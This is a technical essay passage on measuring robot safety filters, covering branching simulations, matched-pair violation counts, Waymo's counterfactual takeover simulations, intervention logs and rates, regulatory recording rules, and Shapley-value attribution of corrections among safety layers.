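A branch is also misleading if the simulator restores the robot and the objects but not the policy's state. Many policies keep an internal memory or a history of recent images, and those that predict chunks of actions may have several left to execute. Without this information, the restored policy makes a new plan, which alone can make the branch differ from the original episode. But if the simulator restores an unfinished chunk that the filter has already partly corrected, a collision in the branch may come from an outdated plan that the policy would have replaced a few steps later. Branching from the start of the next chunk avoids this but misses whatever the rest of the current chunk would have done.

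### A branching method with 128,340 simulations

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) dealt with many of these practical problems while studying the related question of whether it helps to act on a runtime monitor's alarms. The monitor raises an alarm when a robot seems likely to fail its task. The study compared what happened after different responses to the same situation.

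The experiments used two VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated manipulation tasks from LIBERO-Spatial and on LIBERO-Plus, a set of disturbed versions of these tasks. Of the 1,562 original episodes, 262 failed. The simulator's and the policy's states were saved together at the start of each action chunk, every 8 steps for OpenVLA-OFT and every 10 for π0.5, so no branch started in the middle of a chunk.

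From a saved state, the researchers either let the policy continue or first ran a fixed recovery script. The script held the arm still, in some cases lowered it and opened the gripper, and then pulled the arm back before the policy resumed. Each of these branches had only the time left in the original episode, which lasted at most 220 steps. Repeating a branch with no randomness gives the same outcome every time, so they added small random disturbances to the policy's arm movements.

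Every saved state that they tested got 4 branches at first, and those with borderline results got 16. In total, they ran 128,340 branches from 10,083 saved states. If k of K branches succeeded, they estimated the success probability as the lower quartile of the distribution

Beta(k + ½, K − k + ½)

This distribution describes which success probabilities are plausible given the results. Its lower quartile is a cautious estimate, meant to avoid calling a state recoverable because of a few lucky branches. The main criterion for a recoverable state was an estimate of at least 0.5. With four branches, three successes meet this criterion, with an estimate of about 0.58, but two give only about 0.35.

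This method is informative only if a restored state behaves like the original. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore replayed 3,000 saved states with the original random seeds, and all of them reproduced the recorded joint positions exactly. However, a stricter test without random disturbances revealed a mismatch in the observations on tasks with sensor noise. The researchers corrected the error and reran the affected branches. Anyone who uses this method to count violations should compare the policy's inputs as well as the robot's movements.

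To check whether so few branches were enough, they also ran 32 branches from every saved state and for both responses in 20 failed episodes. The original verdict on whether a state was recoverable changed in only 15 of 1,120 cases.

The results depended heavily on what happened after the branch point. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failed episodes on LIBERO-Plus, 14 contained a recoverable state when the policy continued, compared with 33 when the recovery script ran first. For π0.5, the count was 25 of 55 failures either way. For a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers had weakened by adding noise to its actions, the script lowered the count from 51 to 41 of 87 failures.

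Stopping and resetting the robot after alarms had no net benefit on LIBERO-Plus either. One monitor interrupted 7.25% of the OpenVLA-OFT episodes that would have succeeded. The researchers calculated that needless resets would outweigh the benefit if it interrupted more than about 1% of them.

This study measured whether the robot could still complete its task, not whether it would have broken a constraint. All 262 failures were episodes that ran out of time, so the results don't show how often the robot would have hit or damaged something. To measure violations, a study would have to change several parts of the method:

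- The responses to compare would be leaving the filter on and switching it off, and the saved states would be those in which the filter intervened. The simulator would have to save any memory that the filter has too, such as a stored fallback plan.
- The simulator would have to check the failure set at every simulation step. It would also have to continue after the robot completes its task, since an arm can knock something over while it retreats.
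- The estimate would have to be cautious in the other direction. If none of four branches ends in a violation, the lower quartile of the distribution for the violation probability is about 0.01, but the upper quartile is about 0.14. A test for danger should use an upper value.

### Whole episodes without the filter

Filter-off episodes contain no states that the filter created. The policy runs normally from the start, so there is no memory or half-finished chunk to restore. However, a collision can hide later hazards. If a policy would hit a glass at step 30 and a cup at step 80, an episode that ends at the first collision can't include the second. With the filter on, the robot might get past the glass, and the log might contain unsafe proposals for both objects. The simulator also has to predict the whole task, so small errors have more time to grow.

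Episodes run with the filter on and off can differ by chance even when they use the same random seed. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but not which event uses which number. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated vaccination campaign. With the vaccine, the simulation draws extra numbers to decide whether the vaccine protects each recipient, so later events such as recovery times get different numbers than they did without it.

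The same can happen in a robot simulator. A filter that searches for a safe action by random sampling may draw numbers that the simulator would otherwise have used for camera noise, so the noise is different from then on, even if the filter left the action unchanged. Giving the policy, the sensors and the filter separate random number generators prevents this, provided that each number is also tied to a fixed time step. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes a similar solution for disease models, with which every difference between two simulations of the same population is due to the intervention.

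Episodes in which the filter never intervened provide a test for this problem, because the filter-off version should match the original at every step. If it doesn't, something other than the filter differs between the two runs.

### Prevented, remaining and filter-caused violations

Once the episodes are in matched pairs, each pair belongs in one of four groups:

| | Safe with the filter on | Unsafe with the filter on |
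|---|---|---|
| **Safe with the filter off** | No violation either way | Filter-caused violation |
| **Unsafe with the filter off** | Prevented violation | Remaining violation |

A filter might cause a violation by moving the arm away from a person and into a shelf, or by stopping a drone in mid-air. The label "remaining" can be misleading because the two violations in a pair may involve different objects. If the robot hits a glass without the filter and a cup with it, the filter prevented one violation and caused another. Making a separate table for each object solves this problem.

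Suppose a policy runs 100 matched pairs and breaks the constraint in 16 episodes with the filter off and in 7 with it on. These totals are compatible with quite different tables:

| Prevented | Filter-caused | Remaining | Safe either way | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 7 | 84 | 0.004 |
| 11 | 2 | 5 | 82 | 0.022 |
| 16 | 7 | 0 | 77 | 0.093 |

The p-values come from an exact paired test, the exact form of McNemar's test. It uses only the pairs in which one episode was safe and the other wasn't, because the others show no difference between filter on and filter off. If the filter made no difference overall, each of these n pairs would be equally likely to fall in either group. With m pairs in the smaller group, the two-sided p-value is

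p = 2 × Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, for i from 0 to m

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n pairs. In the middle row, n = 13 and m = 2, so the sum is (1 + 13 + 78)/8,192 = 0.011, and doubling it gives 0.022. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did the same calculation for 13 failures that were recoverable with both responses. The recovery script moved the last recoverable moment later in 11 of them and earlier in 2, which also gives p = 0.022.

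The filter in the bottom row of the table prevented the most violations, but it also caused all 7 that occurred while it was on. The totals of 16 and 7 alone don't distinguish it from the filter in the top row, which caused none.

Published results often contain only the totals. Mootz and colleagues ran 150 episodes with each of their filters and without one, using the same start, goal and block position every time. About 48% of the episodes ended in a contact without a filter, and about 7% did with the filter that interfered least with the task. These figures are consistent with the filter preventing contacts in about 41% of the episodes and causing none, or preventing them in about 48% and causing them in about 7%.

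The other two camera-based filters had even fewer contacts, at about 1% and 4%, but the ball reached only 32% and 39% of the reachable goals, compared with 72% without a filter. In some of the cases where these filters prevented a violation, the ball therefore probably stopped and never reached its goal. Task success should appear alongside the two-by-two table, which doesn't include it.

Poorly matched random numbers can also create false entries in the table. Suppose a policy breaks the constraint in 10% of its episodes by chance, and the filter does nothing. If the two episodes in each pair are independent, about 9% of the pairs will look like prevented violations and another 9% like filter-caused ones. The test would usually find, correctly, that there is no overall effect, but both entries would be wrong.

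### Waymo's simulations of what the car would have done

Waymo applied this kind of counting to cars on public roads. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving in the Phoenix area in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and 65,000 miles without an operator, up to September 2020. The operator could take over at any time, much as a safety filter can, so the number of actual collisions didn't show how safely the software drove by itself.

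For each takeover, Waymo simulated the next few seconds as if the operator hadn't acted. The simulation started from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover and used the recorded sensor data. It ran the software version the car had at the time, because Waymo had already used what it learned from these events to improve newer versions.

Waymo then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user. An overlap didn't necessarily mean there would have been a collision, since the other road users had been reacting to the operator's driving. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that would have slowed down for a pedestrian on the pavement, but whose operator saw that the pedestrian wasn't going to cross and drove on. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so in the simulation the recorded vehicle runs into the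 slower car, though a real driver would probably have braked if the car ahead had slowed.

When there was an overlap, Waymo therefore replaced the other road user's recorded movement with movement generated by a model of how people avoid collisions. The model included a reaction time and limits on braking and steering. If the two still touched, Waymo counted a simulated contact and estimated its severity.

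There were 20 actual contacts, and 27 more occurred only in simulations of what would have happened without a takeover. Two of the actual contacts happened after a takeover and would have been more severe without it, so Schwall and colleagues counted them by their simulated outcomes instead. The published totals are therefore 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. None was likely to cause life-threatening injuries.

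| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions and turns | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Another vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Without the simulations, Waymo would have missed more than half of the contacts, and those it did count would have been unrepresentative. Most of the actual contacts were other vehicles hitting the Waymo car from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent. Angled collisions are rare among the actual contacts but make up about half of the simulated ones. In four of these simulated collisions, the Waymo car would have made a right turn into the path of a vehicle passing it on the right. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to trigger an airbag occurred only in simulation.

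The simulation showed no contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers. Waymo counted every switch out of automated mode as a takeover, whatever the reason, so most of them probably had nothing to do with danger. Using the number of takeovers to measure unsafe driving would have overstated it by a factor of more than a thousand.

The simulated contacts depend on assumptions about how other people would react. For simplicity, the model produced a single response to each situation, although real drivers' reaction times vary. In the head-on case, another vehicle was driving on the wrong side of the road at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 miles an hour because the researchers assumed that its driver was impaired and wouldn't react. With an alert driver, there might have been no collision. The simulation could also miss a collision if a driver brakes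 in the model but would have been distracted in reality. Schwall and colleagues suggest calculating a probability for each outcome instead, which can be done by running repeated branches from the same state.

In the two-by-two table, the 27 takeovers where contact occurred only in simulation are prevented violations. The published totals do not separately count contacts that a takeover caused.

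## What should an intervention log record, and what does an intervention rate measure?

All three counts in the previous section need information that a recording of the robot's motion doesn't contain, such as the raw actions or the simulator's saved states, so the software has to record that information while the robot runs.

Even a detailed log can omit the policy's original action. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a dataset of 5,000 simulated episodes in which the VLA policy π0.5 works among obstacles without a safety filter. At every step, the log records the arm's joint positions and speeds, the position of every object, and the arm's distance from three obstacles. However, the software clips each component of the action to the range from −1 to 1, and the log keeps only the executed action. That is enough to test whether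 other models can recognise failures, which is the dataset's purpose, but it doesn't show how far the policy's output went beyond the range. The log also leaves out the simulator's complete state, so it isn't sufficient for branch rollouts.

A log that supports attribution needs these fields at each step:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Time step and position within the action chunk | Matches each action to the state before it, and identifies actions planned before an earlier correction |
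| Raw action, before any clipping | Predicting raw violations |
| Action after each layer, in the same units | Finding the layer that intervened and its correction size |
| Every constraint that failed, and the one that determined the correction | Grouping interventions by hazard |
| Safety margin before and after the correction, and the minimum the filter required | Measuring how badly the action failed, and whether the correction passed |
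| Whether the filter found a solution, what it did otherwise, and how long it took | Separating successful corrections from emergency measures |
| Filter version and settings | Deciding whether two logs are comparable |

Matching actions to states is easy to get wrong. Each row in Tabbara and colleagues' log contains an action and the state it produced, so an engineer who wants to predict what a raw action would have done has to start from the state in the previous row.

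The log should list every failed constraint because several can fail at once. In one of Tabbara and colleagues' set-ups, each obstacle has its own filter. If more than one filter rejects an action, the robot executes the replacement from the filter with the lowest safety estimate. If the log recorded only that filter, it would omit any hazard that was always the second most urgent.

The margin is useful even at steps without an intervention, because it shows which actions a stricter filter would have rejected. This only works up to the first action the stricter filter would have changed, since the robot would have moved differently after that. Margins from different filters may not be comparable, because some filters compute a distance in millimetres while a learned filter may output a number with no physical unit.

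Filters also sometimes fail to find a safe action. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm carrying a conductive object past a charged battery. On 9.0% of interventions, their projection filter found no correction that met its condition, so it cancelled the hand's movement. Tabbara and colleagues' filter tests 100 or 200 candidate actions, depending on the task. If none passes, the robot executes the average action of the learned fallback policy, even if that action would not pass. Without a separate field for these failures, the log would show an ordinary correction in both cases. After a collision, investigators would want to know whether the filter missed the danger, found no safe action, or chose an action that it wrongly rated as safe.

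A log from hardware should also show whether each correction arrived in time. Tabbara and colleagues' filter takes about 220 milliseconds to choose an action, but the robot needs a new one every 50 milliseconds. Their simulator waits for the filter, whereas a real robot would keep moving or stop.

### Summary figures from an invented log

In the following invented log, a gripper approaches a glass, and all distances are in centimetres. The first layer clips each move to at most 5 centimetres, and a safety filter then keeps the gripper at least 1 centimetre from the glass. The margin is the gap that the clipped move would leave, minus the required 1 centimetre.

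| Step | Gap before the step | Raw action | After clipping | Margin | After the filter | Filter's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a second episode lasts 32 steps, and the filter never intervenes. A third lasts 20 steps, and the filter shortens each of the last 10 moves by half a centimetre.

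Tabbara and colleagues define the intervention rate as the fraction of time steps at which the filter overrides the proposed action, averaged over episodes. For N episodes, with T_i steps in episode i, this is

IR = (1/N) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t 1[a_out,t ≠ a_in,t]

where a_in is the action entering the filter and a_out the action leaving it. The three episodes have rates of 37.5%, 0% and 50%, so the average is 29.2%. Pooling all the steps gives a different result, 13 interventions in 60 steps or 21.7%, because long episodes then count for more. A report should specify which method it uses.

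The other figures from the same log are:

- **Correction size:** the mean over the 13 interventions is 0.85 centimetres, and the largest correction is 3 centimetres. Averaged over all 60 steps, including those without an intervention, the mean is only 0.18.
- **Share of episodes with any intervention:** two out of three.
- **Time to first intervention:** step 3 in the first episode and step 11 in the third. For the second, we only know that it would be later than step 32. Leaving that episode out gives an average of 7, which ignores the episode that went best. The median, which counts it as the longest time, is 11.
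- **Separate intervention runs:** two in the first episode, none in the second and one in the third. The average run lasts 4.3 steps.

The third episode has the highest intervention rate, but the filter made only small corrections during a single approach to the glass. The first episode looks worse when measured by the number of approaches or the largest correction, because the gripper approached the glass twice and the filter cut one move by 3 centimetres.

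Engineers also have to decide how large a change counts as an intervention. A numerical solver may return 0.299999 for an action of 0.3, so the comparison needs a tolerance. The log should record the sizes of translation and rotation corrections separately, since adding metres to radians gives a number that depends on the units.

### One policy can have many intervention rates

As policy C in the gripper example showed, harmless proposals can trigger interventions too. To see how this affects the rate in general, let p be the fraction of a policy's proposals that are dangerous. If the filter rejects a fraction d of the dangerous proposals and a fraction f of the harmless ones, then

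IR = p d + (1 − p) f

Only p describes the policy's proposals, and it also depends on which states the filter leads the robot into. With the camera-based filters that Mootz and colleagues tested, a policy that never proposed a dangerous action could still have an intervention rate of 16% to 32%.

Rearranging the formula gives p = (IR − f)/(d − f), but p is very sensitive to f. If the intervention rate is 20% and d is 98%, p is 4.9% when f is 16% and 1.3% when f is 19%. Both d and f can also differ between policies, because each policy visits different states.

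The battery study provides a direct test of how much the rate depends on the filter. A conductive object can short-circuit a battery if it comes close to both terminals at once, but being close to only one doesn't create this hazard. Cao, Song and colleagues ran a VLA policy, OpenVLA, without a filter and calculated at each step whether various rules would have rejected its action:

| Rule | Steps rejected, required clearance 20 mm | Steps rejected, required clearance 40 mm |
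|---|---|---|
| Reject if the object gets too close to both terminals | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Reject if it gets too close to either terminal | 10.9% | 41.9% |

The policy's actions were identical in all four cases because none of the rules affected the robot. Anyone comparing two policies can likewise run each in simulation without a filter and apply one fixed rule to both logs, though the rule may still reject harmless actions.

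When a filter does act, the intervention rate and the number of collisions can change independently. Tabbara and colleagues tested learned filters on simulated tasks, using simple hand-coded controllers instead of VLA policies. In Safe Grab, the robot had to move a block to a goal, and in Safe Wipe, it had to clean a table. In both, it had to avoid one or two objects from a set of three: a milk box, a wine bottle and a book. The controllers ignored this constraint. In the versions below, the filters received the objects' exact positions, and each result is averaged over 50 scenes.

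| Task | Filter | Intervention rate | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab | None | – | 76% |
| Safe Grab | Separate filter for each object | 17.7% | 48% |
| Safe Grab | One filter for all objects | 8.8% | 46% |
| Safe Wipe | None | – | 84% |
| Safe Wipe | Separate filter for each object | 20.4% | 18% |
| Safe Wipe | One filter for all objects | 19.4% | 48% |

In Safe Grab, one filter intervened half as often as the other, but their collision rates differed by only one episode. In Safe Wipe, the filters intervened at almost the same rate, but one allowed far more collisions. Both filters ran with the same controller within each task, so differences between policies don't explain either result.

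Time spent near an obstacle also adds to the intervention rate. Tabbara and colleagues report that the robot often jittered in front of an obstacle without finishing its task, because the controller kept following a fixed plan. Like the one-step count, the rate includes every rejected attempt to pass the same obstacle.

A low intervention rate can also mean that the filter is failing to detect danger. When Tabbara and colleagues replaced the objects in Safe Wipe with ones that weren't in the filter's training data, the rate of collisions with the forbidden object rose from 38% to 56%. The robot also touched permitted objects more often, which the researchers take as a sign that the filter was intervening less.

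Some filters intervene for reasons unrelated to physical harm. In a third task, the constraint was to pick up coloured blocks in a set order, and the controller always reached for the wrong block first. With four blocks and camera images as input, the filter for all constraints overrode the controller on 68.8% of steps. It was mostly steering the arm to the correct block, so this rate isn't comparable with one from collision avoidance.

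### What the filter does after rejecting an action

Cao, Song and colleagues also tested how much the filter's response matters. They put the battery's terminals 50 millimetres apart and directly in the path along which the policy carried the object. An episode counted as hazardous if the object came within 20 millimetres of both terminals at the same time. The filter predicted the object's position three steps ahead and, if its rule failed, responded in one of four ways:

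- Holding cancels the hand's commanded movement.
- Retreating moves the object away from the terminals.
- Projection looks for a nearby action that satisfies a barrier condition.
- Sampled search tries a list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the proposed action, and executes the first that passes.

Each combination ran for 192 episodes. These are the results for the rule about both terminals, with a required clearance of 20 millimetres:

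| Response | Intervention rate | Hazardous episodes | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 26.9% | 44.8% |
| Holding | 20.6% | 3.6% | 14.6% |
| Retreating | 2.0% | 1.6% | 42.7% |
| Projection | 1.7% | 14.1% | 46.9% |
| Sampled search | 3.5% | 21.9% | 50.0% |

Every row uses the same policy and rejection rule, but the intervention rate varies by a factor of 12. Holding probably has such a high rate because the object stays in place and the policy proposes a similar movement again. Projection and retreating have similar rates, but projection left almost nine times as many hazardous episodes.

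Projection and sampled search both try to change the policy's action as little as possible. The researchers attribute the extra hazard to small corrections keeping the object near the boundary, where it is more likely to cross into the hazardous region later. In a further test, letting each corrected action use up 90% of the remaining margin instead of 50% raised the share of hazardous episodes from 10.9% to 17.7% for a rule that combined the other two. A small average correction can therefore accompany more danger, even when the policy is the same.

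The size of projection's benefit is uncertain. The results above imply that it reduced hazardous episodes by about 13 percentage points, but the paper's text gives a reduction of 6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Retreating did better in both versions of the results.

Part of the difference for the either-terminal rule may come from how the study counted hazards. That rule required a clearance of only 10 millimetres, so a correction that left the object 12 millimetres from both terminals would satisfy the filter and still count as hazardous. This can't explain the results in the table, where both distances were 20 millimetres.

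How the two rules compared also depended on the required clearance. At 5 millimetres, with retreating as the response, 31.2% of episodes were hazardous under the both-terminals rule and 8.0% under the either-terminal rule. When the clearance was 20 millimetres for the both-terminals rule and 10 for the either-terminal rule, 1.6% were hazardous under each. An object that approaches both terminals has to come close to one first, so the either-terminal rule triggers earlier at a small clearance.

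Errors in the filter's measurements can push the rate in either direction. Cao, Song and colleagues added random errors to the clearances that the either-terminal filter received:

| Typical error | Intervention rate | Hazardous episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 mm in the position of each terminal | 2.7% | 9.4% |
| 10 mm in the size of the carried object | 1.5% | 12.0% |

Both errors made the filter less effective, but one raised the intervention rate and the other lowered it. If the filter underestimates the object's size, it overestimates every clearance, so it intervenes too late or not at all.

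In another test, the filter reacted only to contact. It intervened on 9.7% of actions but did not reduce the hazard, because two thirds of the hazardous events involved no contact. It also turned 17 successful episodes into failures and only 2 failures into successes.

The experiments were simulations that defined the hazard geometrically and didn't model the electrical fault, so they don't show how often a real battery would short-circuit. The responses ranked similarly with a second OpenVLA policy that carried a bowl. Without a filter, about 9.4% of its episodes were hazardous. Retreating under the both-terminals rule reduced this to 3.1%. Under the either-terminal rule, retreating reduced it to 6.2%, while projection and sampled search intervened on less than 1% of steps and didn't change the hazard rate or task success.

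### What EU law requires machines to record

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery, some of which concern records. It replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to van der Zwaan (2026). Annex III contains four relevant duties:

- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, and provide this information at any time.
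- It must collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention in the software", and of changes to the software or its configuration.
- Its control system must allow a tracing log of data about an intervention and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine went on the market or into service. The period is five years from the upload.
- If the machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must allow the recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. The retention period is one year from collection.

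The second duty belongs to a section on protection against corruption, where "intervention" means access to the software or interference with it, so a filter that shortens a movement doesn't count. The first and third duties correspond to the filter version in an intervention log. The fourth comes closest to covering the filter's decisions, but it doesn't specify fields such as the rejected action or the safety margin. It also may not apply to every learned policy, because the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving".

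The records in the third and fourth duties are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation also exempts machinery designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so it does not cover many experimental robots.

### California's disengagement reports

Under a former rule, companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A disengagement is a switch out of automated driving, for example when a test driver takes over, so a count of disengagements resembles a count of interventions. The requirement didn't cover driving under deployment permits, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California* (2026).

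California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says that new regulations drop the requirement because the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and so "did not provide meaningful safety insights." The car industry had opposed expanding the reports and argued that other measures were more closely connected to safety, and the department agreed. In Waymo's simulations, almost none of the takeovers had prevented a contact, which supports this criticism.

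The former rule was narrower than the department's description of it. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode that followed a detected failure of the technology or that safe operation required. A precautionary takeover therefore counted only if safety had required it, which is hard to establish without predicting what the car would have done otherwise.

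Companies now have to report a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" instead. The California DMV describes this as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. During tests with a driver, it counts only if the driver takes over in response. This excludes routine takeovers from the total, but may also exclude some that prevented a collision. For example, if the software starts to turn into another car's path without malfunctioning, a takeover may not meet the new definition, even though a simulation without the takeover would show a collision.

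## How can corrections and violations be divided among several layers?

If a log contains the action after every layer, engineers can calculate how much each layer changed it. *Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, preprint, June 2026) does this for heating systems in buildings. The setup resembles a robot's safety stack because a policy proposes heating settings and two layers can change them before they take effect.

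### Two safety layers in a heating system

The first layer is a projection filter with a barrier condition, which uses a model of the building to keep the room temperature in a comfortable range. If no available setting satisfies the barrier condition, the filter allows a shortfall but penalises it heavily in its optimisation. The second layer, the "runtime guard", keeps the settings within a range based on recorded safe operation and removes combinations that make no physical sense for the equipment.

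The preprint measures the size of each layer's correction and adds the two sizes to get a total correction. The model also predicts the temperature 15 minutes ahead for the raw and the executed action, starting from the same state. Each action's violation score is the distance of its predicted temperature from the comfortable range.

Wang tested seven controllers in BOPTEST, a set of detailed building simulations. Each controller ran 60 one-day episodes, one for every combination of two buildings, two heating periods, three electricity price patterns and five random seeds. One controller followed hand-written rules. The other six came from training three models in two ways, either by imitating recorded safe actions or with an added limit on the filter's corrections. The models were a large neural network, a small one, and a model of similar size to the small one that includes a quantum circuit.

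| Controller | Raw violation | Executed violation | Filter's correction | Guard's correction | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.736 | 0.302 | 0.516 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Large network, imitation | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.504 | 85% |
| Large network, limited corrections | 0.028 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.140 | 61% |
| Small network, imitation | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.129 | 0.340 | 72% |
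| Small network, limited corrections | 0.053 | 0.363 | 0.121 | 0.138 | 53% |
| Quantum model, imitation | 0.048 | 0.316 | 0.140 | 0.189 | 57% |
| Quantum model, limited corrections | 0.043 | 0.305 | 0.138 | 0.123 | 47% |

The filter more than halved the violation score of the hand-written rules, which is a clear case of masking. The large network trained by imitation had about a twentieth of the rules' raw violation. Its total correction was larger, at 0.590 compared with 0.516, so by that measure it relied more on the safety layers. However, 85% of that correction came from the guard, which checks whether settings are unusual, not whether the room will be comfortable.

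For all six learned policies, the executed actions had a higher predicted temperature violation than the raw actions. Both predictions start from the same state, so the filter and the guard together must have caused the increase. The guard is a plausible cause because it ignores temperature, but the policy with the largest guard correction had the smallest increase. Predicting the violation for the filter's output, before the guard changes it, would show which layer was responsible.

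Splitting the correction also changes how one of the preprint's main results looks. Limiting the quantum model's corrections during training reduced its total correction by 0.068, but only about 0.002 of this came from the filter. Wang warns that a policy can reduce the total just by staying inside the guard's range, which doesn't show that it has learned what the filter enforces. The raw violation also had a statistically significant drop of 0.0055, or about a tenth. According to one caption, this model has the lowest total correction of any learned policy, but in the table both ordinary networks with limited corrections have lower totals.

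Wang then ran 300 episodes with the guard off. The gap in raw violation between the two quantum models grew sixtyfold, from 0.0055 to 0.333, and the filter's correction was 0.184 smaller for the model with limited corrections. Wang takes this as confirmation that the policy itself had improved. However, the barrier filter was still on, so the test doesn't show how either model behaves alone. The larger gap also suggests that the guard had been keeping both models in states where the difference between them hardly mattered.

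Removing the guard had a much larger effect on the large network with limited corrections. Its energy use rose from about 586 kilowatt-hours to 2.6 million, a physically absurd figure. Part of its training had relied on a learned model of energy use, and without the guard the policy chose settings for which that model was badly wrong. That the guard was preventing this could not be inferred from its average correction of 0.140, so the size of a layer's corrections is a poor measure of how much depends on them.

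These results come from a single-author preprint that counts a violation when the temperature predicted one step ahead is uncomfortable. We can't infer from them how corrections would be divided among the layers of a robot that has to avoid collisions.

### The same action with a different split

The heating study measured the guard's correction after the filter had already acted. How much this matters is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose the policy proposes a speed of 5, one layer clips speeds to 3, and a safety filter allows at most 1:

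| Order | Clip's correction | Filter's correction | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip first | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Filter first | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Swapping the layers doubles the filter's correction without changing the policy or the robot's motion. Two laboratories could therefore report different filter corrections for the same policy if one clips actions before the filter and the other after it.

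Adding up the corrections can also exaggerate the overall change. If a filter reduces 5 to 1 and a later smoothing layer raises it back to 3, the corrections are 4 and 2. Their sum is 6, although the action changed by only 2. To avoid this, engineers can count only the part of each correction that lies in the direction of the overall change:

p_k = (a_k − a_(k−1))ᵀ (a_K − a_0) / ‖a_K − a_0‖

where a_0 is the raw action and a_K the executed one. These values always add up to the distance between the two, provided that they differ. Here the filter gets 4 and the smoothing layer −2, which makes it clear that the second layer undid half of the first one's work. The formula doesn't remove the dependence on order, though.

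### The Shapley value

The average in the table above is an example of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. Let v(S) be the result when only the layers in the set S are switched on, with v = 0 when all are off. For n layers, the share of layer i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of layers in S. This is what layer i adds when someone switches the layers on one by one, averaged over all possible orders. The layers keep their usual positions in the stack, and only the order of switching them on varies.

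In the example, the clip alone changes the action by 2, the filter alone changes it by 4, and both together change it by 4. The clip adds 2 if it is turned on first and 0 if it is turned on second, so its share is the average, 1. The filter adds 4 if it is turned on first and 2 if it is turned on second, so its share is 3.

Economists use the same calculation to divide a model's output among its inputs. According to Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, it is the only method with all of these properties:

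- The shares add up to the whole result.
- They don't depend on the order in which someone lists or removes the inputs.
- An input that never changes the result gets a share of zero.
- If the result is a sum of several quantities, each share is the sum of the shares for those quantities.

A layer's share can still be negative if the layer works against the others. Audoly and colleagues caution that reading the shares as proportions can then be misleading.

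The method works for violations too, but each combination of layers needs its own episodes, since a different combination takes the robot to different states. Suppose an engineer runs the same 100 episodes with each combination of a clip and a filter, and finds violations in 30 with both off, 20 with only the clip, 6 with only the filter and 5 with both. Together, the layers prevent 25 violations on balance. There are at least three ways to divide these:

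| Method | Clip | Filter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off one layer at a time | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Switch on one layer at a time | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 19.5 | 25 |

Switching off one layer at a time leaves 9 prevented violations unassigned, because either layer alone would prevent them. Switching on one layer at a time counts those 9 twice. Both figures can still be useful. An engineer deciding whether it's safe to remove the clip needs the first row, which shows that violations would rise by 1 in 100 episodes. The Shapley value of 5.5 would be wrong for that decision because it also includes violations the clip prevents when there is no filter.

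Testing every combination of K layers takes 2^K sets of episodes, so three layers need 8 and six need 64. Wang tested the two-layer heating system with both layers and with the filter alone. Dividing the prevented violations between the layers would also require tests with the guard alone and with neither layer.

Dividing the correction at a single step takes less work. The log contains the robot's state, so an engineer can pass the raw action through each combination of layers without running new episodes, as long as the layers have no internal memory or the log records that memory.

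The shares also depend on what counts as one layer. If the speed example has two identical filters instead of one, the clip's share falls from 1 to 0.67, even though the second filter does not change the executed action. Grouping the two filters restores the original split. Audoly and colleagues recommend such groups mainly because they reduce the number of combinations.

### Dividing responsibility between decision-makers

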